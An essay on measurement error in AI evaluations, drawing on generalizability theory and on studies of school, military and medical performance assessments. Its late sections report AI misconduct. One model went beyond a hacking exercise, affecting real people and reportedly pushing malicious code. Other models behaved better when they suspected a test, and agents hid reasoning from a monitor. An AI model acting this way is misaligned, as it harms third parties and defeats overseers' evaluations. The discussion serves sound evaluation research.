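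Adding raters or tasks helps only up to a point. With ten tasks, even an unlimited number of raters would raise the relative coefficient only to 0.77. With two raters, an unlimited number of tasks would raise it to 0.89, because the two raters might still favor particular systems. *Ask Which, Not How Good* finds a similar ceiling for benchmarks scored by AI models, and criticizes evaluators for reflexively running more items in response to noise.

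These figures assume that every rater scores every system. If each system had its own pair of raters, so that raters were "nested" within systems, a system could rank lower because its pair was severe, and the relative coefficient for ten tasks would fall from 0.66 to 0.56. Nesting raters within tasks would instead raise the coefficient to about 0.71. In that design, a new pair of raters would score all the systems on each task, so any favoritism would average out over 20 raters instead of two.

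The right choice depends on variance components that nobody knows in advance. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends a small pilot study to estimate them. In its applications, which used AI models as graders, one or two factors usually accounted for most of the variance, and the choice of grader was the most common of these. An evaluator who assumed that tasks always matter most would have focused on the wrong source of error.

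### The Spearman-Brown formula

Long before generalizability theory, test developers had a formula for predicting how much more reliable a test would become if they lengthened it. If a test has reliability $\rho$, the Spearman-Brown formula predicts that a test $k$ times as long will have a reliability of

$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

A decision study gives this result when there is only one facet. If tasks are the only source of error, four times as many tasks will cut the error variance to a quarter, as the formula assumes.

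With two facets, the formula overestimates the coefficient. Starting from 0.66, it predicts 0.88 whether the evaluator quadruples the tasks or the raters, but the actual figures are 0.82 for tasks and 0.74 for raters. The prediction is too high because increasing one facet doesn't reduce the error from the other, whether that error comes from raters who favor particular systems or from tasks that do. The overestimate is smaller in Brennan's example of a writing test, where doubling the number of essay questions raises the coefficient from 0.74 to 0.82 and the formula predicts 0.85.

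### Fixed and random facets

All these calculations treat tasks and raters as random facets, meaning that the ones in the evaluation stand in for many others the evaluator could have used. A facet is fixed if the evaluator would use the same tasks, or the same raters, in every repetition and doesn't want to generalize beyond them.

Fixing a facet can greatly improve the coefficient without any change in the data. If the evaluator cares only about these ten tasks, a system's particular strength on them is part of what the evaluator wants to measure. The systems × tasks term moves from the error to the real differences, and the relative coefficient becomes

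$$\frac{4 + 1.2}{4 + 1.2 + 0.5 + 0.4} \approx 0.85$$

instead of 0.66. In Brennan's example the same step raises the coefficient from 0.74 to 0.88. The cost is that the evaluator can no longer draw conclusions about other tasks. This is sometimes reasonable, for example if a company wants to automate ten specific jobs. But most people who read a benchmark score want to know how a system would do on similar work, so they are treating the tasks as random even if the evaluator did not. *AI Cartography* (2026), which applies the theory to rankings of AI models over six benchmarks, likewise notes that what counts as "true" variance and what counts as error depends on the decision.

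Fixing every facet would reduce the error to zero by definition, because each repetition would use the same raters and tasks. Brennan dismisses this idea because "no measurement procedure is that precise!"

Evaluators often fix a facet without noticing. When two raters score the same single task, the correlation between their scores counts the systems × tasks component as a real difference between systems, because both raters see the same strengths and weaknesses. With the invented components, this correlation is (4 + 12)/(4 + 12 + 1 + 8), or 0.64. But if the evaluator wants to know whether the systems would rank the same way with another rater and another task, the relevant correlation is 4/25, or 0.16. Brennan argues in the 2000 article that such correlations between raters are almost always too high as estimates of the reliability of people's scores. The correlation of 0.75 on Vermont's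 fourth-grade writing test has the same problem, because the test had only one question and another question might have ranked the students differently.

The opposite mistake is to treat a facet as random when the tasks were chosen for a reason. Shavelson admits that hardly any study of job performance samples its tasks, judges or occasions at random. The military chose tasks partly because they were common, important or practical to test. A researcher can still treat a facet as random if its members are exchangeable with others that could have replaced them. Because Epoch dropped its easy chart-making task, the remaining tasks are probably harder than Epoch's work as a whole. The results may generalize to other tasks Epoch would have picked in the same way, but no formula can extend them to tasks it would have left out.

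### Estimating the components

Researchers can't observe the components directly. The traditional method is analysis of variance, which calculates a "mean square" for each source of variation. Each mean square mixes several components, and researchers subtract some from others to separate them. For systems the calculation is

$$\hat\sigma^2(s) = \frac{MS(s) - MS(st) - MS(sr) + MS(str,e)}{n_t n_r}$$

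With six systems, ten tasks and two raters, the invented components would produce mean squares of 122, 32, 18 and 8 on average. The estimate would then be (122 − 32 − 18 + 8)/20 = 4, which matches the invented value.

In any one study, chance will move the mean squares away from these averages. If the six systems were very similar and their mean square came out at 38 instead of 122, the variance estimate would be −0.2. A variance can't be negative, so a negative estimate must come from sampling error or from a model that doesn't fit the data. The usual remedy is to set the estimate to zero. Shavelson does this in an analysis of tank crews from three companies, where differences between companies made up only 0.3% of the variation in scores.

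This remedy has two versions. Cronbach and colleagues suggested using the zero to calculate the other components, which biases their estimates. Brennan's version leaves the other calculations unchanged. In either version, a zero means only that the study found no sign of a difference. With only two raters, a zero for systems × raters is weak evidence that other raters would rank the systems the same way.

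Bayesian methods avoid negative estimates by ruling them out from the start. Shavelson wrote in 1991 that the computation was too complex for most practitioners, but that complexity is no longer much of an obstacle. *Knowledge without Wisdom* uses a Bayesian method to give each coefficient a credible interval, a range in which it probably lies. This is an improvement because a coefficient of 0.66 means little if the data are also compatible with 0.2.

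Analysis of variance also assumes continuous scores, which is a problem when scores can take only two values, such as "safe" and "harmful". Shavelson cites work on achievement tests with right-or-wrong items which found that the method tended to overestimate error and underestimate reliability. Safety evaluators who score outputs as pass or fail should therefore use a model designed for two-valued scores.

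### Measuring a few systems instead of many students

A school study may include hundreds of students, but an AI evaluation often compares only a handful of systems, as Epoch's did. However many tasks the systems attempt, the variance between systems can be estimated only from the systems included. *Ask Which, Not How Good* estimates its error variance with tens of thousands of degrees of freedom (independent pieces of information), but an estimate of the variance between $n$ systems has only $n - 1$.

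In the invented example, if all the effects are normally distributed, a researcher with 200 students, ten tasks and two raters would estimate the between-student component of 4 with a standard error of about 0.6. With six systems in place of the students, the standard error would be about 3.9, almost as large as the component itself. The evaluator could easily conclude that the systems hardly differ, or that they differ far more than they do. The coefficient would also be unreliable, because this component is in both its numerator and its denominator.

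Even a perfect estimate of the coefficient would apply only to a particular group of systems. Suppose an evaluator compares only the leading systems, which are so similar that the variance between them is 1 instead of 4. If the error variance stays at 2.1, the relative coefficient falls from 0.66 to 0.32. If the evaluator instead adds some much weaker models and the variance between systems rises to 16, the coefficient rises to 0.88. The raters and tasks are no better than before, but weak models are easy to tell apart from strong ones. An evaluator could therefore raise the coefficient just by including a few obsolete systems.

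The standard error of measurement, which is the square root of the error variance, doesn't have this weakness because it leaves out the variance between systems. It is also easier to use. In the example with ten tasks and two raters, the absolute standard error is $\sqrt{3.7}$, or about 1.9 points out of 20. If the threshold is 12, a system that scores 13 might well have failed with other tasks and raters, while a system that scores 18 would probably still have passed. The absolute coefficient doesn't show this difference, because it is 0.52 whatever a system scores.

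When two systems attempt the same tasks and have the same raters, the standard error of the difference between their scores is $\sqrt{2 \times 2.1}$, or about 2 points. The scores would have to be about 4 points apart before the evaluator could be 95% confident that the gap was real. With 40 tasks, the required gap falls to about 2.6 points. *Ask Which, Not How Good* reports a minimum detectable difference of this kind, so readers can see whether one system's lead over another is large enough to take seriously.

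In a 2000 article, Brennan makes a similar case for the standard error in schools. A tester might accept a low coefficient if each student's score was accurate enough, since the coefficient may be low just because the students are alike. Brennan still thinks it is often sensible to report both the coefficient and the standard error, and always advisable to publish the variance components. Publishing the components seems right for AI evaluations too, because other researchers could use them to work out the error for their own number of tasks and raters.

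Estimating standard errors also requires enough data. With six systems, ten tasks and two raters, the evaluator would estimate the relative error variance of 2.1 to within about 0.7, which is precise enough to be useful. But the absolute error also depends on how much raters differ in severity, and two raters give only one comparison. The evaluator would estimate that component, whose true value is 2, with a standard error of about 3.3. If the two raters happened to be equally severe, the scores would seem much safer to compare with a threshold than they are.

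## Error from the choice of tasks

In school studies, the equivalent of the systems × tasks component is the person-by-task interaction, which was usually the largest source of error. Suppose one student scores 6 on a first experiment and 3 on a second, while another scores 3 and then 6. The two students have the same average, and so do the two experiments, so all the variation is interaction. A test with only one of the experiments would show a large gap between students who are equally good overall.

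### Paper towels and sow bugs

Shavelson and colleagues gave hands-on science tasks to fifth and sixth graders in California. In "Paper Towels", students used laboratory equipment to find out which of three paper towels soaked up the most water and which the least. In "Bugs", they ran experiments to find out whether sow bugs prefer damp or dry places, and light or dark ones. Students could earn up to six points on each task, for their method as well as their conclusion.

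Both tasks require a student to set up a fair comparison and draw a conclusion from it. But some students who did well on Paper Towels did worse on Bugs, and others did the reverse. The tasks were about equally hard for one group of 26 students, whose mean score was 4.43 on Paper Towels and 4.49 on Bugs. A school would have reported nearly the same average with either task, but different students would have had the highest scores.

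When two raters scored about 50 students' notebooks from the two tasks, the person-by-task interaction made up 82% of the variance in scores. Real differences between students made up only about 15%.

### Five data sets

Shavelson and colleagues repeated the analysis on four other data sets. In a mathematics study, 105 sixth graders wrote answers to three problems, one of which was to describe a green rectangle over the telephone so that a friend could draw it. In a science test run by the California Assessment Program, students moved between five stations, where they classified leaves, identified a rock or tried to work out why fish were dying in a lake. The other two data sets came from the military. Retired noncommissioned officers watched 26 Navy machinist's mates carry out 11 engine-room tasks and 150 Marine Corps riflemen carry out 35 tasks.

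| Data set | Person-by-task interaction | Differences between people | Relative coefficient, one task and one rater | Tasks needed for about 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science (towels and bugs) | 82% | 15% | 0.15 | 23 |
| Mathematics | 49% | 18% | 0.21 | 15 |
| California science test | 48% | 29% | 0.32 | 8 |
| Navy | 60% | 14% | 0.19 | 17 |
| Marine Corps | 55% | 9% | 0.12 | 35 |

The third column is the absolute coefficient for one task and one rater, which is the share of total variance that comes from differences between people. In every data set, the interaction accounts for more variance than differences between people do, from about 1.7 times as much in the California test to about 6 times in the Marine Corps.

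Shavelson and colleagues found that raters contributed almost no error, and concluded that one well-trained rater may be enough. Vermont's raters agreed far less, probably in large part because the tasks in the portfolios differed from student to student, while the raters in Shavelson's study scored every student on the same tasks.

The exact percentages are uncertain. The 82% comes from only two tasks, and students were scored on a single attempt at each, so the interaction also includes ordinary day-to-day variation. The gap between 82% and California's 48% is also hard to interpret. Shavelson and colleagues suggest that the students may have differed, or that California's tasks produced more consistent results because they told students which steps to follow. If the second explanation is right, listing the steps makes results more consistent but makes the task less like real scientific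 work.

The pattern still appears in new data. *What Do Digital Traces Predict?* (2026) used two tasks to analyze how well 136 students reasoned about material they found online. On one of its scores, the student-by-task interaction accounted for 64% of the variance. Stable differences between students accounted for 8%, which was not significantly different from zero. Because the study had only two tasks and one attempt at each, it has the same weaknesses as the paper-towel analysis.

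### How many tasks are enough

The last column of the table follows from the one before it. For the science tasks, the Spearman-Brown formula with 23 tasks gives

$$\rho_{23} = \frac{23 \times 0.15}{1 + 22 \times 0.15} = \frac{3.45}{4.30} \approx 0.80$$

The formula works well here because tasks are the only large source of error. It also comes within one task of the published figures for mathematics, California and the Navy. For the Marine Corps it gives about 30 tasks, compared with the published 35.

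Each California task took about 15 minutes, so the eight tasks needed to rank students reliably would take two hours. Comparing each student with a fixed standard would require about ten tasks, or 2.5 hours. Shavelson and colleagues point out that multiple-choice science tests also need many questions, typically 40. Those tests are practical because each question takes very little time.

The New Standards Project, a partnership that included 18 states and 6 school districts, had the same problem with much longer tasks. In spring 1993 it tried out mathematics tasks on more than 20,000 students, and the "long" tasks took one to three hours each. About 150 people, most of them teachers or curriculum supervisors, scored the work. To qualify, a scorer had to match the agreed scores on 16 of 20 sample responses, and 94% did. On all but one of the long tasks, scorers gave the same score on a 4-point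 scale 60% to 75% of the time.

Agreement between raters is far from perfect, but *Generalizability of New Standards Project 1993 Pilot Study Tasks in Mathematics* (Linn, Burton and colleagues, 1995) found that tasks caused much more error than raters did. In one group of 54 fourth graders, three raters scored the same two long tasks. The correlations between different raters were 0.44 to 0.57 on one task and 0.72 to 0.81 on the other. The correlations between the two tasks were only −0.05 to 0.26, including when the same rater scored both. A student's score on one task was therefore almost useless for predicting the score on the other.

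Linn and colleagues estimate that a student would need to complete 9 to 17 long tasks to reduce the standard error to 0.25, which would put the score within about half a point of the student's universe score 95% of the time. Each task takes at least an hour, so this would require at least nine hours of testing in one subject. A coefficient of 0.80, a different target, was harder to reach in some groups of tasks. With two raters per task, the best of six groups of long tasks needed about 8 tasks to reach it, while another group fell short even with 15.

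In that weaker group, getting the standard error below 0.25 took 13 tasks with one rater each or 11 tasks with two. The second rater saves two tasks but raises the number of scores needed from 13 to 22. A school might accept this because every long task takes at least an hour of class time. In AI evaluations, systems usually work quickly and expert graders are expensive, so adding tasks will usually be a better use of grading time than adding a second rater.

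The project also used "short forms", each of which had four short right-or-wrong questions and took an hour. About four of these forms were enough for a coefficient of 0.80. A student's score on a short form also tended to predict the score on a long task better than another long task did. This result is uncomfortable for the reformers, who had promoted long, realistic tasks as better evidence of what students could do. The short forms probably did better because each one averaged over four questions.

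### The reformers' objections

One objection from some reformers was that the researchers had defined the subject too broadly. If "science" includes circuits, rocks and sow bugs, they argued, students will be better at some parts than others, and the inconsistency reflects the definition of the subject. Shavelson and colleagues replied that the California Assessment Program had designed its test to fit the state's science framework, and the interaction was still large. The framework may itself have been broad, but California wanted to report on science as the state taught it, not on each topic separately, so the problem affects the kind of claim schools wanted to make.

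Reformers also argued that the tasks weren't parallel, or interchangeable versions of the same test. Shavelson and colleagues replied that making the tasks more alike could make them less representative of the subject, and that they had already tried nearly identical tasks. In "Electric Mysteries", students used batteries, bulbs and wires to work out what was inside six black boxes. Each box held two batteries, a battery and a bulb, a bulb, a wire, or nothing. The equipment and the reasoning were the same each time, but students who succeeded with one box often failed with another, and the interaction between students and boxes was again the largest source of error.

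The mystery boxes are good evidence that better-matched tasks would not solve the problem, but they are weaker evidence about its cause. Each student had only one score per box, so the interaction between student and box can't be separated from random error. A student might have misunderstood one kind of circuit or left a wire loose. In either case, a teacher who had seen the student's work on only one box would have predicted poorly how the student would do on the other five.

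### Patient cases in medicine

Medical researchers had run into this problem two decades earlier. In the early 1970s, groups at Michigan State University and McMaster University looked for a general skill of clinical problem-solving by observing doctors and students with standardized patients, people trained to act out an illness. Norman (2005) reports in *Research in clinical reasoning* that everyone worked in much the same way, forming several possible diagnoses within minutes and then gathering information to test them. The experts' early ideas were better, but success on one case poorly predicted success on the next. Correlations between cases were typically only 0.1 to 0.3, a result that Elstein labeled "content specificity" and that is also known as case specificity.

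These correlations are close to the single-task coefficients from schools and the military and have similar consequences. By the Spearman-Brown formula, an examiner would need about 10 cases to reach a reliability of 0.80 if the correlation is 0.3, and 36 if it is 0.1.

Performance may vary between cases partly because each case requires different medical knowledge. Norman, Tugwell and colleagues (1985) set out to test this in *Knowledge and clinical problem‐solving* by giving residents and less experienced clinical clerks a series of simulated patients. Differences in knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because a later review, *Clinical Reasoning*, reports little consistency even between cases with the same diagnosis, which resembles the mystery-box result.

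*How specific is case specificity?* (2006) analyzed three examinations that 6,342 graduating medical students took in Canada, each with about 35 written cases and one or more questions per case. About 80% of the error came from differences between questions within the same case, so patients were not the main source of inconsistency. The interaction between graduates and questions was more than five times as large as the interaction between graduates and cases. With a fixed amount of testing time, two or three questions per case gave the most reliable scores, but reliability only ranged from 0.54 to 0.58 across all designs.

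In *Case Specificity*, Kreiter and Bergus raise the more basic doubt that some of the inconsistency may be measurement error. Suppose one case measures skill so roughly that doctors' scores on two repetitions of it would correlate at only 0.3. Their scores on two different cases would then correlate at about 0.3 even if both cases depended on exactly the same skill. If the problem is measurement error, repeating the same case would help, but if doctors really are better at some cases than others, only new cases would. Examiners can't easily test which is true with people, who remember cases they have already seen.

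Under both explanations, adding different cases makes an exam more reliable. *Assessing professional competence* (van der Vleuten and Schuwirth, 2005) compares the reliability of several kinds of medical exam at different lengths. An oral exam based on patient cases had a reliability of 0.50 after one hour and 0.82 after four. A more standardized exam, in which students rotate through simulated patient encounters, had reliabilities of 0.54 and 0.82 after the same times. Van der Vleuten and Schuwirth conclude that reliability depends on sampling enough cases and examiners, and that standardization alone doesn't provide it. They used only one study for each type of exam, so the exact figures are weak evidence. But the comparison suggests that subjective grading can be reliable if it covers enough different work, which is encouraging for people who use expert judgment to evaluate AI.

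### The system-by-task interaction in AI

Few researchers have estimated how much the relative standing of AI systems changes from task to task on open-ended work. Estimates are especially scarce for long professional tasks graded by people. The best available figures come from short tasks graded by machines.

*Ask Which, Not How Good* is the closest equivalent to the school studies. In one part, 42 systems answered 42 questions from MT-Bench, a set of open-ended chat prompts, and nine AI models graded the answers from 0 to 5. The variance between systems was 0.044, and the variance from the system-by-question interaction was 0.286, or 6.5 times as large. That ratio is slightly higher than the one for Marine Corps riflemen. If the choice of questions were the only source of error, an evaluator would need 26 questions to rank these systems with a coefficient of 0.80. Disagreement between graders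 would raise that number.

The 42 systems also differed widely in ability, ranging from 2024 models to the leading models of 2026. Limiting the analysis to ten current frontier models reduced the share of variance due to systems on MT-Bench from 4.5% to 2.8%. Customers and regulators often want to compare models of similar ability, and the choice of questions matters most in those comparisons.

A different set of questions gave a much better ratio. In the same study, Atul Anand tried out 71 questions on five systems and kept those on which the systems' scores differed most. On these, the variance between systems (0.456) was about equal to the interaction (0.474). But Anand warns that the questions don't represent any natural range of tasks. They make it easier to tell systems apart, but a ranking based on them may not hold for the work that a user cares about. The reformers would have faced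 the same trade-off if they had made their tasks more alike.

Other researchers use methods that leave the interaction out. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, predict whether an AI agent will solve a coding task from the agent's ability $\theta$ and the task's difficulty $\beta$:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \beta)}}$$

Under this formula, an agent that is more likely than another to solve one task is more likely to solve every task. The method predicted results on new tasks significantly better than agents' average success rates did, so general ability and task difficulty explain part of the pattern. However, it can't show how much agents' strengths in particular kinds of work matter, because it assumes that agents have none. Automated tests decided whether each agent succeeded, so the results may not carry over to work that needs a human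 judge.

AI evaluators could settle the question Kreiter and Bergus raised about doctors. A system can attempt the same task 20 times with no memory of earlier attempts. If its scores vary as much between attempts at one task as between tasks of similar difficulty, the apparent interaction between system and task is mostly luck. If its scores are steady on each task but differ between tasks in ways that other systems' scores don't, the system has real strengths and weaknesses.

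### Generalizing to an occupation or a class of harm

The Marine Corps data are relevant to claims that an AI system can do a whole job, because the tasks came from a large domain that defined a rifleman's job. They included setting up a helicopter landing zone, installing a field telephone, performing CPR and measuring distances on a map. The score from a single task watched by a single examiner had a coefficient of 0.12, so an officer who saw a recruit install the telephone perfectly would have learned very little about how good a rifleman the recruit was overall.

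Adding a few more tasks doesn't reduce this error much. In the weaker New Standards group, three long tasks with two raters each would leave a standard error of about 0.47 on a 4-point scale, so a student's universe score could easily be almost a full point higher or lower than the score the student received. Three successful projects by an AI system may be just as weak a basis for a claim about its ability in accounting or law, and nobody can calculate the actual margin of error until someone measures the interaction for that kind of work.

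These calculations also assume that the tasks are a fair sample of the job. Demonstrations usually aren't, because people share the impressive ones. If a developer tries fifty tasks and publishes the best five, the result shows that the system can sometimes do those five things, but not how often it would succeed on the rest of the job. Publishing the best twenty instead would not remove the bias.

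Schools could partly avoid the problem by reporting results for groups of students. In the California science test, Shavelson and colleagues estimated that 100 students per school and only five tasks would rank schools with a coefficient of about 0.80. This works because one student's weakness at classifying leaves cancels out another's strength. Someone evaluating an AI system can't get the same benefit by running it 100 times. Repeated runs average out luck, but every run has the same underlying strengths and weaknesses.

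Safety scores also depend on the choice of benchmarks. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six leading models on four benchmarks covering social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and the tendency to refuse harmless requests. The interaction between models and benchmarks accounted for about 59% of the random variance, so a model that did well on one kind of safety often did relatively badly on another. A combined safety score had a generalizability coefficient of 0.25. Gringras projects that even with 12 benchmarks and twice as many software set-ups around the models, the coefficient would rise only to about 0.51.

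These estimates are very rough because they come from only six models and four benchmarks, and the plausible range for the coefficient runs from 0 to 0.88. Gringras reasonably concludes that a single combined score shouldn't decide whether a company releases a model. The reformers' complaint about broad domains is also stronger here than it was in school science, because bias and sycophancy are different problems and there was little reason to expect a model's record on one to predict its record on the other. Evaluators can avoid this part of the problem by reporting each kind of harm separately.

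Reporting each kind of harm separately still leaves the problem of sampling tasks within each kind. A model that refuses five requests for help with fraud might agree to a sixth that involves a different scheme, just as students who had worked out one mystery box were often wrong about the next.

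## Error from the occasion and the method of testing

A model that refuses a request for help with fraud today might agree to the same request tomorrow. Repeating the request might reveal this inconsistency, but testing more fraud schemes would not. School researchers usually gave each task only once, so they couldn't see this kind of inconsistency. One small part of the 1993 science study was an exception.

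### The same tasks in May and October

Shavelson and colleagues had 26 students do Paper Towels and Bugs in May and again in October. Two raters scored the students' notebooks from both dates. The table shows where the variance came from.

| Source of variation | Variance component | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between students | 0.07 | 4% |
| Students × tasks | 0.63 | 32% |
| Students × occasions | 0.00 | 0% |
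| Students × tasks × occasions | 1.16 | 59% |
| Everything else, including raters | 0.11 | 6% |

The largest component, students × tasks × occasions, means students' strengths changed between the two dates. One student might do better on Paper Towels in May and on Bugs in October, while another might do the opposite. The zero for students × occasions means students didn't have generally good or bad days. If some had learned a lot of science over the summer, they would have gained on both tasks, but the study found no sign of that.

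A single score, from one task on one occasion with one rater, had a coefficient of 0.04, partly because most of these students scored high, which left few lasting differences between them to detect. The sample is also too small to show which of the two large components is larger. If the effects are roughly normal, the gap between them (0.53) has a standard error of about 0.6.

### Telling task error from occasion error

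When students do each task once, the estimate for students × tasks also contains the component that changes between occasions:

$$\sigma^2(\text{students} \times \text{tasks})_{\text{one occasion}} = \sigma^2(pt) + \sigma^2(pto)$$

Here $p$ stands for students, $t$ for tasks and $o$ for occasions. With the retest figures, the sum is 0.63 + 1.16 = 1.79, or about 91% of the total variance. A researcher with only the May scores would have attributed all 1.79 to the choice of task, although about two-thirds of it came from something that had changed by October.

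Lee Cronbach and three colleagues made this criticism in 1997. Shavelson's group had called the choice of tasks the "Achilles' heel" of science performance assessment, and had suggested using many tasks, sorting them into similar groups before sampling, or both. Sorting is cheaper than adding tasks, but it doesn't reduce the error that arises when a student's performance on the same task changes from one day to the next. Shavelson and colleagues re-examined their data and, in *Note On Sources of Sampling Variability in Science Performance Assessments* (1999), accepted the criticism and concluded that both components were large.

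The correction changes the explanation for the errors, but schools would still do better to add tasks than to repeat them. With the retest components and one rater, ten different tasks done once each would give a coefficient of about 0.25, compared with about 0.08 for one task done ten times. Students' day-to-day variation also differs from task to task, so adding tasks averages out both that variation and the error from the choice of tasks.

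### Four ways to test the same skill

Shavelson and colleagues also tested 186 students on Electric Mysteries and Bugs by four methods. Experts watched students do the experiments, and raters scored the notebooks in which students recorded their work. The students also ran simulated versions on a Macintosh and answered short written questions.

The method made a large difference to the average score. Out of six points, students averaged 3.90 on the computer, 3.35 under observation, 3.21 from notebooks and 1.85 on short answers. With a pass mark of 3, the average student would have failed only on short answers.

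The methods also ranked students differently. With scores averaged over both tasks, the average correlation between two methods was 0.42. Notebook scores correlated much more strongly with observation scores, at 0.84 on Electric Mysteries and 0.71 on Bugs, so a school could reasonably collect notebooks instead of paying experts to watch students.

It would be easy to conclude from the 0.42 that some students are good with computers and others with equipment. But the variance components suggest otherwise:

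$$\frac{0.84}{0.84 + \frac{0.70}{2} + 0.14 + \frac{1.30}{2}} \approx 0.42$$

The 0.84 in the numerator and denominator is the variance between students, and it matches the notebook correlation only by coincidence. The 0.14 measures how far students did consistently better with one method than another. Removing it would raise the result only to 0.46. Most of the error comes from the students × tasks component (0.70) and from a residual (1.30) that includes luck on the day.

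This fits the 1999 reanalysis, which also revised the finding about methods. It concluded that observation, notebooks and computer simulation were equally interchangeable, and that unstable student performance limited how well any of them agreed. It didn't extend this conclusion to short answers. Notebooks probably matched observation so well in 1993 because both recorded the same experiment on the same day, while the simulation required a new attempt.

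### Rerunning an AI system

For an AI system, a new occasion can be a rerun under the same settings, an updated model or a changed setting. Reruns are the easiest to study.

Differences between runs of the same test can matter a great deal for safety. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines a hacking exercise in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access switched on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations. A single run would have missed this behavior about four times out of five.

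In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) report the most detailed recent measurements of run-to-run variation. They ran AI agents 64 times on each question from GAIA, a benchmark that requires reasoning and tools, and FRAMES, a benchmark that requires combining facts from several documents. They calculated an intraclass correlation, which here is the share of variance that comes from differences between questions rather than between attempts at the same question. On GAIA's hardest level, the correlation was 0.30 for GPT-4o and 0.63 for GPT-5. On FRAMES, it ranged from 0.50 to 0.74 across eight model set-ups.

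On GAIA, GPT-5's results varied more between attempts at the same question than GPT-4o's did, although Mustahsan and colleagues take GPT-5's higher intraclass correlation as evidence that it was more consistent. Their variances imply a variance between attempts of about 0.094 for GPT-5 and 0.044 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o was very consistent because it nearly always failed, getting only 6.6% of the questions right. Its intraclass correlation was low because nearly all the questions were too hard for it, so its results hardly differed from one question to another. For GPT-5, random variation between attempts would alone give a single run through the 26 questions a standard error of about 6 percentage points.

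The study also shows how to divide a fixed budget between new questions and reruns. With $n$ questions and $T$ attempts at each, the variance of the average score is

$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{nT}$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between questions and $\sigma_w^2$ the variance between attempts. The total number of attempts, $nT$, is fixed by the budget, so only the first term can shrink, and it shrinks as $n$ grows. With 400 attempts, 100 questions tried four times each give a standard error 68% lower than 10 questions tried 40 times, if the questions vary five times as much as the attempts do. That ratio is higher than any the study found. But even with GPT-4o's figures on the hardest questions, where attempts varied more than questions, the reduction would be 61%. This is the same result as in the school data, and it favors new tasks.

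These benchmarks have answer keys, and an AI model checked the answers against them, so the figures may not apply to open-ended work. In *The Dice Roll Method*, Żatuchin (2026) asked AI models for brand recommendations, which have no correct answer, and counted the brands they named. Across 250 different questions, five runs of each gave a coefficient of 0.96. Across five versions of a single question about gifts, five runs of each gave only 0.27, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.52. The second figure is lower because results differed much less between the versions than between the 250 questions.

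Żatuchin recommends running a small pilot to estimate the variance between runs and the variance between questions. Dividing the first by the second and multiplying by four gives the number of runs needed for a coefficient of 0.80. The gift-question estimate would imply about 54 runs, but its range is so wide that Żatuchin sensibly doesn't recommend a number. The results should be read with some caution, because Żatuchin's company sells a product based on the method, and the first version of the paper included results from synthetic data that Żatuchin has since replaced. Counting brands is also much simpler than judging a research report. Estimates of run-to-run variation are still scarce for long work that experts grade by hand, because each new attempt is easy to produce but takes as much work to grade as the first.

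### Updates and settings

Reruns can't average out an error that affects every run. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, METR (2026) published observations of the model's ability to do AI research. The observations dated from September 23 and were based on an early snapshot, so more runs on that snapshot could not have shown the effects of any later changes to the model.

The software around a model also affects its score. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, changing the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and prompts, moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. The company that hosts the model can affect scores even more. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes a test in which Epoch ran GLM-4.6 on the GPQA Diamond science questions through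 15 hosting services. The model scored around 80% on some and below 40% on others. The causes included cut-off responses and lower output limits than the services had advertised. Running the model 100 times through one of the worst services would have made the estimate more precise without correcting this error.

### When a system suspects a test

Averaging over occasions also assumes that the test occasions resemble ordinary use. Shavelson's students knew in both May and October that adults were testing them, but the researchers weren't trying to learn how they would do the paper towels task unobserved. Safety evaluators also want to know how an AI system behaves when it thinks nobody is checking. If it behaves better whenever it suspects a test, its results may be steady from run to run and still be wrong about normal use.

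AI systems now often suspect that they are being tested. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), AISI reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of cases in one alignment evaluation. A news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), adds that OpenAI's agents wrote down noticeably less of their reasoning when OpenAI told them a monitor was watching.

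A system can wonder whether it is in a test without acting differently. Repeatability depends on what cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, calls evaluation invariance, meaning that a system behaves the same whether or not it believes it is in a test. In its own audit of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found that awareness of a test seemed to shape a real choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how the behavior changed, or by how much. The objection is fair, because the 43% could include both trivial choices and decisions not to cheat.

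The effect can be measured by changing what the system believes while keeping the task the same. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an informal experiment that did this with a task designed to tempt models into cheating. Adding one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but the older Fable 5.1's rate only fell from 57% to 53%. Rerunning the Fable 5.2 test a hundred times with the line included would have given a reassuring figure near 7% every time. The work took a couple of days, peralice calls it very tentative, and one task can't show how large the effect is elsewhere. The measured effect may also be an underestimate, because Fable 5.2 could already have suspected a test in some of the runs without the line.

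The same problem affects how people interpret AISI's hacking exercise. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this reflects better training or awareness of being tested. Repeating the exercise unchanged can't settle the disagreement, because both explanations predict good behavior in the test.

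### Benchmark scores and hand-graded work

At Epoch, two AI models with similar scores on a benchmark index differed widely on hand-graded work. The *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale of ability. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart gave Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 166 on the index and GPT-6 Astra 169, and both models scored 65% on Epoch's work tasks. Their successors, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, were again roughly level on the index in November, but Hong found that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on hand-graded work, 17 points behind Fable 5.2.

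Both rounds used tasks from Epoch's own work, and the verdict depends partly on the standard Epoch sets for its employees. On a data center analysis, two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor but not of an employee.

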